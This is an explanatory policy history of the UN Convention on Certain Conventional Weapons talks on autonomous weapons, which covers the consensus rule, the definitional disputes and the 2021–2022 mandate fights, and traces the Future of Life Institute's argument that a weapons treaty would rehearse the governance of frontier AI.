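# From the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons to calls for an international frontier AI agency

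## The weapons convention, its consensus rule and the other places where states meet

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty through which governments restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. Since 2013 its member states have discussed autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The states have never agreed to negotiate a treaty on these weapons. After 2023 some of the people and organisations involved in the talks also called for treaties, an inspection agency or limits on computing power for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Many others who wanted such measures had no part in the weapons talks.

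In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva for a conference that could have opened treaty negotiations. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026), but the United States and others objected. The conference closed without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed what it called a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published the same day, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that campaigns on weapons and advanced AI, blamed the CCW's consensus principle and urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Three days earlier FLI had published a statement condemning the AI company Anthropic for pursuing AI that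 can build itself.

A few definitions are needed before turning to two procedural questions: why so large a majority did not get a treaty negotiation, and what "elsewhere" might offer.

### Autonomous weapons, frontier AI and compute

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who addressed the Geneva talks in 2015, explained autonomy by comparing it to a chess program in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. People write the program and start it, but it then picks its own moves in positions that nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon similarly picks targets based on what its camera registers after launch, which is information the operator did not have when launching it. The weapon doesn't need consciousness or malice to do this. A drone that a pilot steers remotely is not autonomous in this sense.

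Borderline cases are less clear. Russell treats antimissile defences as autonomous but not lethal, since they fire at missiles, not people. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use a definition that would seem to include such defences: weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. They also report that states remain divided over what the term covers. The two readings differ over the word "lethal", which UN documents include in the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

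Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising contracts and answering medical questions, whereas a chess program only plays chess. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so a law that listed models by name would soon be out of date. People who want to regulate frontier AI therefore look for measurable criteria to base the rules on.

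Their usual candidate is compute, the computing power that developers use to train a model (adjust its internal numbers by running it on large amounts of data) or to run it afterwards. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day, and ten thousand such chips perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ in a hundred days. The chip's rating is a speed, in FLOP per second, while the total is an amount, in FLOP. A compute cap, which is a legal limit on the compute used to train or run one AI system, can apply to either, so readers of such proposals have to check which.

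Autonomous weapons and frontier AI overlap less than the shared word "AI" suggests. Russell argued that all the component technologies for an autonomous weapon already existed by 2015, before today's general-purpose models. A small armed quadcopter can hunt for human shapes without such a model. A treaty on these weapons might therefore not limit frontier AI, and they might still be built under a compute cap. But experience of how governments negotiate could carry over from one subject to the other.

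### A framework with protocols attached

The CCW itself contains almost no rules about particular weapons. It is a framework of general provisions, and the prohibitions sit in separate protocols that states attach to it. There are five, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, summarises as follows:

| Protocol | Subject | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| I (1980) | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | Bans weapons designed to injure with them |
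| II (1980, amended 1996) | Landmines, booby traps and similar devices | Restricts their use and bans undetectable anti-personnel mines |
| III (1980) | Incendiary weapons | Bans their use against civilians |
| IV (1995) | Blinding laser weapons | Bans their use and transfer |
| V (2003) | Explosives left behind after fighting | Sets duties to clear them, record them and protect civilians |

The *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW), as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2005, requires a country that joins to accept at least two of these protocols and lets it add others later. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only those that accept. Membership therefore varies by protocol. In July 2023, 119 of the CCW's 126 parties had accepted Protocol I, but only 97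 had accepted Protocol V. The design appeals to anyone worried about a new weapon, because states can add a protocol on it without reopening the rest of the treaty.

Protocol IV gave campaigners against autonomous weapons a concrete example of that attraction. In 1995 states banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. According to UNODA, they did so before anyone had used one. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), legal consultant Natalie Nunn reads the case as one in which states spotted an emerging capability, judged its defining effect unacceptable, and prohibited it while still allowing lasers for range-finding and targeting. She would likewise ban autonomous systems that select and engage human targets without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest.

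Blinding lasers are only a loose parallel for autonomous weapons. A laser built to blind has one purpose, and armies could fight without it, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a missile, a boat or a quadcopter. Russell counted more than a dozen nations working on highly capable autonomous weapons. Landmines may be a closer but less encouraging precedent. Armies already relied on them when states tightened Protocol II in 1996. The revised protocol did not ban them completely, and Nunn recounts that governments and campaigners who wanted a total ban turned to a separate process, which produced its own treaty in 1997.

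### From informal talks to a protocol

States usually take up a new subject in the CCW through informal meetings of experts. They held three on autonomous weapons, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The chairs submitted the reports of these meetings under their own responsibility, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), so no government had to endorse them.

The parties can then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, as they did for autonomous weapons at the end of 2016. Every party may take part, and other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may attend, so the group is not the small panel of specialists its name suggests.

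The parties set the expert group's mandate at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference, held about every five years. According to the United Nations' *Meetings and documents*, they can instruct the group either to study a problem or to negotiate a new protocol, and much of the quarrel in Geneva is about which it should do. The mandate that ran up to the November 2026 conference, reproduced by the United Nations (2025), gave the group ten days a year and a remit that included "options related to the normative and operational framework". Under such wording, delegates can discuss and even draft rules without committing anyone to a treaty.

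Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, circulated a draft negotiating mandate before the conference. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the mandate called for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol due at the end.

Once negotiators have a text, a conference of states can adopt it as a protocol and governments can start to accept it. This need not be slow. States adopted the protocol on explosive remnants of war in November 2003, after two years of expert work. They have not agreed on a new protocol since, as FLI noted in *Key Forums Shaping the Global Debate on Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

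### What consensus means

The CCW works by consensus at each of these formal steps. The chair puts a proposal to the parties, and it passes if none objects. A single country can therefore block it, as Human Rights Watch complained in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021).

FLI's *Key Forums* describes the consensus rule as a requirement that every member agree. That is closer to unanimity, because consensus requires only that no state objects. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent, or let it through and state its reservations afterwards, and a government that doesn't attend can't block it. Consensus is therefore somewhat easier to reach than unanimity. It also encourages vague texts, since drafters can keep removing whatever would provoke an objection. But a state determined to object can block a text under either rule.

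The convention's articles never use the word "consensus". Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties (at least eighteen) agrees, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference. That conference "may agree" on a protocol, and must adopt it in the same manner as the original convention. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) contain no voting formula either and refer delegates back to Article 8. The expert group's mandate does require consensus, both for conducting its work and for adopting its report. The articles therefore let a majority call a conference, and only settled practice stops that majority from trying to outvote the other parties there. Changing the practice would take a conference decision, which any party could oppose.

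The practice extends to procedural matters. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the parties restricted what observers could do, so the meeting went ahead informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

Not every treaty requires consensus. The rules that UNODA publishes for meetings under the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions require parties to make every effort to reach general agreement, but if that fails, they allow two-thirds of those present and voting to decide a matter of substance. If the CCW had the same rule and all 128 parties voted, a decision would need 86 votes. Midway through the November 2026 conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).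 If all 98 were CCW parties and voted for one, they would have exceeded that threshold by 12 votes.

That may not have been worth winning, because no protocol binds a state that has not accepted it, and outvoted states can stay out. The CCW's preamble stresses the desirability of bringing in every country, "especially the militarily significant States", and those states might join a protocol that they have let through. But consensus also lets a government block rules that it would never have had to follow. Nunn argues that the CCW can act as a "regulatory ceiling", where waiting for consensus means taking the least ambitious result that the most reluctant states will tolerate. Choosing a forum therefore involves deciding whether a weak text that includes the major military powers is worse than a strong one without them.

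### The General Assembly and summits

The UN General Assembly is the obvious alternative. All 193 UN member states have one vote each, and even important questions need only a two-thirds majority of those voting, so a handful of objectors cannot stop a resolution. One on autonomous weapons passed in 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Blanchard and Goussac point out that holding the discussion in the CCW's expert group confines it to part of the law of armed conflict, whereas the Assembly can also take up human rights or international security. But the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states. In a typical one, on the CCW itself, the Assembly "calls upon" countries to join the treaty. It can also ask the Secretary-General for a report, hold consultations, or convene a conference to negotiate a treaty. It convened such a conference for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear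 Weapons, but none of the nuclear-armed states took part.

A summit is even less formal, since the host government decides whom to invite and the meeting typically ends in a declaration that governments may endorse or not. Sixty countries took part in the 2023 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produced a non-binding "Call to Action" that did not call for binding rules. The United States also presented its own political declaration there. No single state can block a summit declaration, because a state that disagrees can decline to endorse it. A host can also move fast and invite only governments that are likely to agree. The declaration may still influence later national laws or treaties, but it creates no legal duties, so a state can abandon it without breaking an obligation. There may also be no next meeting unless another government offers to host one, as South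 Korea did for REAIM in 2024.

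## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2022

The talks grew out of an April 2013 human rights report in which Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. He recommended that states suspend work on such weapons while a panel studied the question. When the Human Rights Council took up the subject in May, Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban. The United Kingdom said it would not support one, because existing humanitarian law (the rules on how armies may fight) was sufficient. The United States wanted the discussion to continue in a forum that dealt with that law. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries' positions, records all three statements.

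Angela Kane, then the UN's top disarmament official, brought Heyns's report to the attention of diplomats who seldom read human rights reports. She recalled in Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* that the discussions needed a "home" and that the CCW, with its ban on blinding lasers, seemed to everyone a perfect fit. In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to a mandate proposed by the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, according to FLI's timeline, *Milestones in the Global Legal Framework for Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Under the wording reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the chair was only to convene an informal meeting "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area.

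France chaired the first meeting in May 2014, and Germany chaired the next two. Delegates spent much of the time learning about the subject, since few knew it. At the 2015 meeting the American delegation said it was "premature to try and determine where these discussions might or should lead" (United States, *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, 2015). Kane thinks the talks lost something when the parties created the expert group at the end of 2016, because every state then gained a veto over the written record as well as any treaty.

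### Russell, the open letters and "Slaughterbots"

Stuart Russell became involved in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support. By the time he spoke in Geneva in April 2015, he had decided that moral arguments would not move the governments that mattered, so he appealed to their self-interest. Campaigners mostly warned that the weapons would hit civilians by mistake, but Russell worried more about weapons that worked as intended. Because nobody has to supervise each one, a small group could launch as many as it could afford. A quadcopter carrying three grams of explosive could kill a person at close range, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. They would be a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which he thought the major powers should fear most. He pointed out that President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 for a similar reason.

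Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that he was very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British, whom he most needed to persuade. He suspected that the two countries wanted to keep their military lead.

In July 2015 supporters of a treaty published an open letter through FLI calling for a ban. It was signed by 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people. In August 2017 the founders of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, wrote a second letter, also published through FLI, urging the CCW's parties to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. That November Russell brought "Slaughterbots", a short film that FLI had helped to fund, to Geneva. In the film, a fictional arms executive demonstrates a tiny killer quadcopter, and unknown attackers then use such drones on the US Congress and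 on students. Millions of people watched it online. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

Some effects of this work can be traced. The British defence secretary, Michael Fallon, replied to a letter from AI researchers in 2016 but refused their request. Pictures from the film gradually replaced the Terminator in news articles. The US Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, added the mass-destruction argument to its explainer in about 2022, by Russell's account. A government that changed its vote or policy because of the letters is much harder to find. Thirty countries had called for a ban by 2020, but those in the Human Rights Watch survey mostly cited ethics, humanitarian law or the precedent of blinding lasers. The United States, Russia and Britain continued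 to oppose a treaty, and Russell concluded in 2022 that advocacy and public outreach had "yielded little progress so far".

Russell had also tried compromise. In late 2019 Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded FLI, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. They discussed a ban that would cover only small anti-personnel weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed exploding projectiles below 400 grams, offered a precedent. The major powers could have kept their autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft. But Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who spoke for Stop Killer Robots, called this a fringe view (Kahn, 2021, *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*), and campaigners said they were just as worried about the larger weapons. Russell thought the idea was better than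 nothing but far from ideal, because it would accept in practice that machines may decide whom to kill.

### The dispute over definition

Fallon replied in 2016 that fully autonomous systems did not exist and might never exist, and that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". Russell examined this answer in evidence to a House of Lords committee (UK Parliament, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023). He thought Britain had acted in good faith throughout the talks, but he was puzzled that its government opposed a treaty banning weapons without meaningful human involvement when it had said it opposed such weapons.

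The only explanation Russell could find was Britain's definition of an autonomous weapon. Most participants in Geneva called a weapon autonomous if it could find, select and attack targets without human intervention. The British definition, as Russell described it, required a machine capable of accepting "higher-level intent", and Britain classed anything that followed an identifiable set of rules as merely "automated". Most of what other countries called autonomous weapons were therefore only automated in Britain's terms. By promising never to build autonomous weapons as it defined them, Britain gave up only "weapons that may never exist". Russell added that a drafter can narrow a broad definition by listing conditions, but can't narrow one that already covers no weapons.

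Like Britain, other states favored narrow definitions of autonomous weapons. Russia argued in 2018 that the expert group should consider future systems with "advanced" artificial intelligence and exclude existing weapons. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that, at a late-night session in August 2019, the Russian delegation exasperated the others by repeatedly insisting that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons. India wanted to treat the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. China supported a binding agreement, but Kahn reported that its definition would have exempted much of the AI-enabled equipment it was developing.

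A dispute of this kind can stop a negotiation even if no state rejects a treaty outright. A state need only argue that delegates must agree on a definition before they discuss rules, and then hold to a definition the others cannot accept. India maintained that states can't regulate what they haven't defined. Pakistan disagreed, arguing that autonomy is a capability engineers can add to existing weapons. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute later gave Pakistan's side some support, writing on the ICRC's blog that states have often based prohibitions on something other than a class of weapon. They have restricted mines based on whether a person's approach detonates them, and incendiary weapons based on where armies use them. Not every opponent of a treaty insisted on a definition. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the United States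 proposed that the group identify the weapons' characteristics instead of negotiating a definition.

### Eleven principles and a missing phrase

The expert group first met in November 2017, under an Indian chair. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiations on a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, meaning the selection and attack of targets. The group did not agree to that, but it did agree on ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added one more, and the CCW's parties adopted all eleven that November. In shortened form they are:

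- Humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons.
- Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since machines cannot be accountable.
- Human–machine interaction, which may take various forms, should ensure that any use is lawful.
- States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command.
- States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
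- Those who develop or acquire the weapons should consider hacking, terrorists and proliferation.
- Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment.
- States should consider how the technology could help them to comply with the law.
- Policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology.
- Policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

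Nearly all of this restates existing law or good practice, and the group affirmed it "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The third principle was the new one, and negotiation weakened its wording. Most delegations wanted to say "human control". Australia and the United States objected that people read "control" in different and even contradictory ways, and the Americans preferred "human judgement", the term in their own military policy. Other governments offered alternatives including "supervision", "involvement" and "authority". The American delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's report, although earlier reports had used it, and "human–machine interaction" replaced it. A soldier who presses a launch button is interacting with a machine, so a government could accept the principle without accepting any particular degree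 of control.

The British campaign group Article 36 (2019) was unimpressed that the 2019 version added only one paragraph to the 2018 text. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin were more positive and saw a consensus, reached between 2017 and 2019, that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited. Both readings seem partly right, because states had agreed that there was a limit but not where it lay or whether they needed new law to set it.

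The group's meeting schedule also required consensus. Almost all states wanted the group to meet for thirty days over 2020 and 2021. Only Russia objected, citing the convention's poor finances, and it insisted on twenty. The parties agreed on ten days in 2020 and left the number for 2021 open, at between ten and twenty. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that after the pandemic began, an objection to holding the 2020 session partly online, because such a meeting had "no official status", contributed to a last-minute postponement of that year's annual meeting. The parties did not agree on their programme for 2021 until April of that year.

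### The case against a treaty

The states that objected to a new treaty had a serious case, starting with existing law. The American delegation called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework for the regulation of all weapons" in armed conflict (United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017)), and Russia also held that existing law was enough. That law already forbids attacks that don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat the prohibition or outlaw weapons that armies could use lawfully, some of which might save lives. The United States devoted a working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, to that possibility and argued in Geneva that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. Israel suggested that future systems might obey the law better than human soldiers do.

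States disagreed about what existing law requires. Bruun recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that Austria, Brazil and the ICRC said the law calls for value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement. Saying that the rules apply is not enough when governments read them so differently.

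Another objection was that it was too early for a treaty. Israel said in 2013 that the weapons did not exist, and Turkey called the issue "still hypothetical" in 2016. Australia and South Korea both thought a ban or treaty talks "premature" in 2018. In 2020 the American delegation told the group that "form must follow function" (United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020)), which suggests that states should settle what rules should achieve before choosing between a treaty and something looser. The claim that there was nothing yet to regulate became harder to defend in 2021, when UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before. Turkey's ambassador later denied that the Kargu had ever been autonomous, but Russell told the Lords committee that he had kept a copy of the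 original advertisements, which promised autonomous hits on human targets.

Robert Trager, a political scientist who attended the December 2021 meetings, gave Kahn a better version of the argument. He said governments knew exactly what they were giving up when they negotiated on landmines and cluster munitions, but nobody yet knew how useful autonomous weapons would become. Bruun notes that the CCW's outright prohibitions mainly cover weapons in which armies had shown no interest, so the early ban on blinding lasers may not be a counterexample.

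Trager also doubted that governments would give the weapons up. He wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that major powers generally don't renounce a militarily important technology they cannot replace, and that smaller powers won't if they fear their neighbours will keep it. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, but other countries could tolerate this because they or their allies had nuclear weapons. Pakistan, among the keenest supporters of a treaty, maintained that it needed autonomous weapons to counter India unless a ban covered every country. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the United States feared that a formal treaty would hamper the countries that complied while doing nothing about other dangerous uses of algorithms.

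Russell proposed controlling hardware. He accepted that nobody can stop the spread of software, and that an inspector who approved a drone's code could not prevent its owner from replacing it the next day. A treaty could instead require a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit of every remotely piloted weapon, and a matching number of human piloting stations. Inspectors could look for mass production, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This might work for small drones in the millions, but it would probably not reassure a government worried about a rival's handful of autonomous submarines.

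The remaining argument was for consensus itself, which kept most of the states building autonomous weapons in the talks. In 2021 the American delegation described the essence of multilateralism as recognising differences and continuing to work until states reach consensus. The United States later credited the expert group's results to the military, legal and technical specialists whom delegations brought. Norway, the Netherlands and Germany wanted stronger rules, but in 2022 they too still maintained that the CCW was the appropriate place for the talks.

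### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

The objecting states did not change their position, but those who wanted new rules changed what they were asking for. Many of the early statements had called for a complete ban. *Areas of Alignment*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, observed that by 2020 states were proposing a combination of prohibitions and regulations. Diplomats came to call this the two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits some autonomous weapons, and the second limits how armies may use the others, for instance by restricting the types of target or the area or length of an operation. By Bruun's count, three of the CCW's five protocols already combine prohibitions with restrictions.

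States then had to decide which weapons belonged in which tier. France and Germany inspired a proposal to prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones, but several delegations doubted that anyone could distinguish the two. In 2021, views converged on regulating weapons by how armies use them, whatever their level of autonomy, and on prohibiting systems that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. Governments would give up very little by accepting that prohibition, because such systems are already illegal. Other proposals would also have prohibited weapons that are inherently unpredictable or outside meaningful human control. The ICRC, which endorsed new binding rules in May 2021, also wanted to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons to target people. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland disputed the legal basis for that prohibition.

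Support still grew quickly. Thirty countries had called for a ban by 2020, and in March 2022 Stop Killer Robots counted 70 CCW parties that wanted to negotiate a binding instrument containing both prohibitions and regulations. Some of the increase was probably due to the change in the proposal, since a government that would never accept a total ban could accept this combination and argue later about what to prohibit and what to regulate.

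### The Review Conference of December 2021

The expert group was supposed to bring recommendations to the Sixth Review Conference, and in 2021 it met for twenty days, more than in any previous year. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that states record their progress in a political declaration and then adopt a mandate to work towards an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico wanted a declaration that did more than repeat the 2019 principles. The United States also worried that the word "instrument" implied a treaty. Russia opposed the whole proposal and wanted to renew the old mandate unchanged.

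Pecsteen appealed for "constructive ambiguity". By the last evening the group had agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that delegations had considered various conclusions but had not reached consensus on them. The substance of Pecsteen's draft became a "Chairperson's summary", which did not commit any delegation. Bruun reports that many delegations considered Russia's opposition a significant obstacle, but Kahn also listed the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Israel as opposed to any binding restrictions.

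The Review Conference opened on 13 December, and on 17 December the parties adopted a compromise delegates had worked out informally. Under the new mandate, the expert group would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and meet for ten days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. The mandate did not mention negotiating a treaty or rule one out. The US representative called it "a dream mandate" because it left every outcome open. Acheson (2021) reports in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that Austria's delegation said the argument that something is better than nothing was "not very convincing on this issue". Sixteen mostly European and Latin American states, including Germany, Italy and Brazil, complained in a joint statement that countries should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

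### The procedural disputes of 2022

When the expert group convened under its new mandate on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian delegation refused to let it meet formally. The delegation argued that sanctions made it harder for Russian experts to fly from Moscow, so a formal meeting would discriminate against them. Germany replied that travel was less convenient but still possible, and Switzerland said it had imposed no entry restrictions on Russian officials. The British delegation recalled that pandemic rules had kept it away from the Review Conference three months earlier, and it had not delayed the proceedings. Acheson, who follows the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (2022) that the dispute took two of the session's five days. Russia then allowed only informal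 discussion, with the webcast switched off.

In those three days delegates discussed more concrete proposals than before. Six states, among them the United States, Britain and South Korea, proposed non-binding principles and good practices. Britain suggested a manual on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, proposed a roadmap to a new protocol, and by July a group of eleven had drafted a protocol. FLI also took part in the year's sessions, according to the list of participants in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

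The group's second session opened on 25 July. Flávio Damico, the Brazilian chair, had drafted conclusions on what human control requires and how states might secure it. Delegates spent most of the week on these conclusions, but they were deleted because a few states would not accept them. The adopted report lists the kinds of proposal that states had made, from binding instruments to "no further legal measures", without favouring any of them, so any government could accept it. It also reaffirms that humanitarian law applies. Acheson, in *Road to nowhere* (2022), attributed the deletions to a small group of states, while Article 36, in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022), blamed an effective Russian veto.

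On the final evening, after the interpreters had left and the meeting had moved to another room, Russia tried to have the non-governmental organisations removed. The United States, Pakistan and nine other countries defended their right to attend, and Damico let them stay. The group then recommended continuing in 2023 under almost the same mandate, adding only that it would "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

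## The argument that a weapons treaty would prepare the way for AI governance

FLI campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, although Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, thought a new CCW protocol unlikely and expected incremental progress at best. FLI wanted the treaty both because of what the weapons could do and because it thought governments needed practice in coordinating on AI. Jones described the weapons as an early test of whether countries can do so. If they could not avoid an arms race over these weapons, it was "nearly impossible to see" how they would avoid a reckless race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

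Anthony Aguirre (2020), a physicist who co-founded FLI, made the case at greater length in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. He posted it on 11 November 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users debate how to do the most good. He had the impression that some readers there doubted that autonomous weapons mattered much.

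### The direct dangers

Like Russell, Aguirre thought that small anti-personnel drones could become weapons of mass destruction, which he defined as weapons that let one person kill many people without an army or similar organisation. He supposed that a factory could make the drones for $100 each. If half failed, each death would cost $200, which he doubled to $400 to cover delivery, so killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. He considered the drones about as cost-effective as a nuclear weapon and far cheaper to develop. He also thought people would be more willing to use them than nuclear weapons, because they leave buildings standing and can pick out victims by uniform, face or ethnic group.

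He worried most about escalation. An army wants to know how its own weapons will behave, but when they fight other autonomous weapons, an enemy can exploit any predictable behavior. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons less predictable as well as faster, and a clash could then grow before anyone had time to stop it.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the weapons would save soldiers' lives. Aguirre weighed those lives against the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines saves D lives in a conventional war but raises the probability of a nuclear war, which would kill N people, from p to q. Expected deaths go from D + pN to qN, so they rise whenever q − p is greater than D/N. Aguirre estimated D at tens of thousands at most and N at one to seven billion. If D is 50,000 and N is one billion, raising the probability of nuclear war by one in 20,000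 would cancel the benefit.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated instead that automation would save some 650,000 lives over three decades if it cut deaths in conflicts involving states, then about 87,000 a year, by a quarter. The critic accepted that a 10% rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought that figure too pessimistic, partly because incidents that kill fewer people might be less likely to escalate. Both calculations depend on how much the weapons change the risk of nuclear war, and neither side had a measurement of that.

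A later paper, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), supports part of Aguirre's concern. It argues that machine learning already lets weapons replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, which makes it politically easier to start a war. It adds that this danger requires fewer assumptions about future technology than the dangers of AGI do. A weapons treaty might therefore be worth having even if governments learned nothing about AGI from it.

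### A dry run for AGI

Aguirre called the governance of autonomous weapons "a dry-run, and precedent" for the governance of AGI. He thought a treaty would give rival governments experience in negotiating over AI and lead them to build institutions that they could not improvise later. It would also draw a line between decisions that people may delegate to machines and decisions they may not, and show that rivals can stop a race that harms them both.

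He considered whether existing institutions could grow into this role, such as the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries that issues AI principles), standards bodies and the EU. He objected that they deliberately leave out military matters to make agreement easier, and so avoid the questions of national power that a race to AGI would raise. That objection still holds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems intended exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and that similar exemptions recur across the jurisdictions it covers.

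Aguirre also thought weapons were an easy place to start. AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and few companies yet made money from them. He called the issue "the easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to succeed in coordinating. He would have banned slaughterbots first, because they had little military value to major powers, and would probably have left missile defences alone.

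This part of the argument has had the most direct test, and it has held up badly. Six years later the CCW still had no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and Uppsala University (2026) observes that the states most actively developing autonomous weapons are the ones blocking consensus. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had predicted that AI weapons, which looked like a relatively easy area for agreement in 2020, would become a harder one "in proportion to their battlefield utility".

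If weapons were the easy case, the failure of the Geneva talks is a bad sign for AGI governance, and by Jones's reasoning a very bad one. But the consensus rule let any one state block a mandate, so the failure may be partly due to the forum's rules rather than the difficulty of regulating weapons.

FLI turned to frontier AI without waiting for a weapons treaty. In 2023, it called for a pause in training larger models. Aguirre defended that call in comments collected in *All of aaguirre's Comments + Replies*, arguing that developers were racing without reasonable assurances of safety.

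### The exchange with Pace and Habryka

Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who both helped to run LessWrong, replied to the post there. Pace began by restating the argument that the weapons mattered in their own right, but that the world would also need global rules on AI. On this argument, the treaty looked like one of the easier steps and a test run for more complex rules. He compared this approach to a country without drug laws that first bans the sale of poison and works out the details of regulating pharmaceuticals later.

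He doubted the comparison held. He gave at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from efforts to automate science and engineering or to create profitable services, and he did not see why treaties about warfare would be the right tool for that. He also doubted anyone could write a weapons rule as simple as a ban on selling poison. If the rule required human approval, someone could press "confirm" every time without understanding the decision. A treaty that achieved little might still use up countries' and companies' goodwill toward global regulation.

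Aguirre saw no reason to treat goodwill as finite. He expected agreements to provide precedents and mechanisms for further ones, in "more of a virtuous than self-limiting cycle", although he acknowledged that goodwill might work more like political capital, which a party can use up. If he had to choose, he would prefer a treaty on powerful AI to one on weapons.

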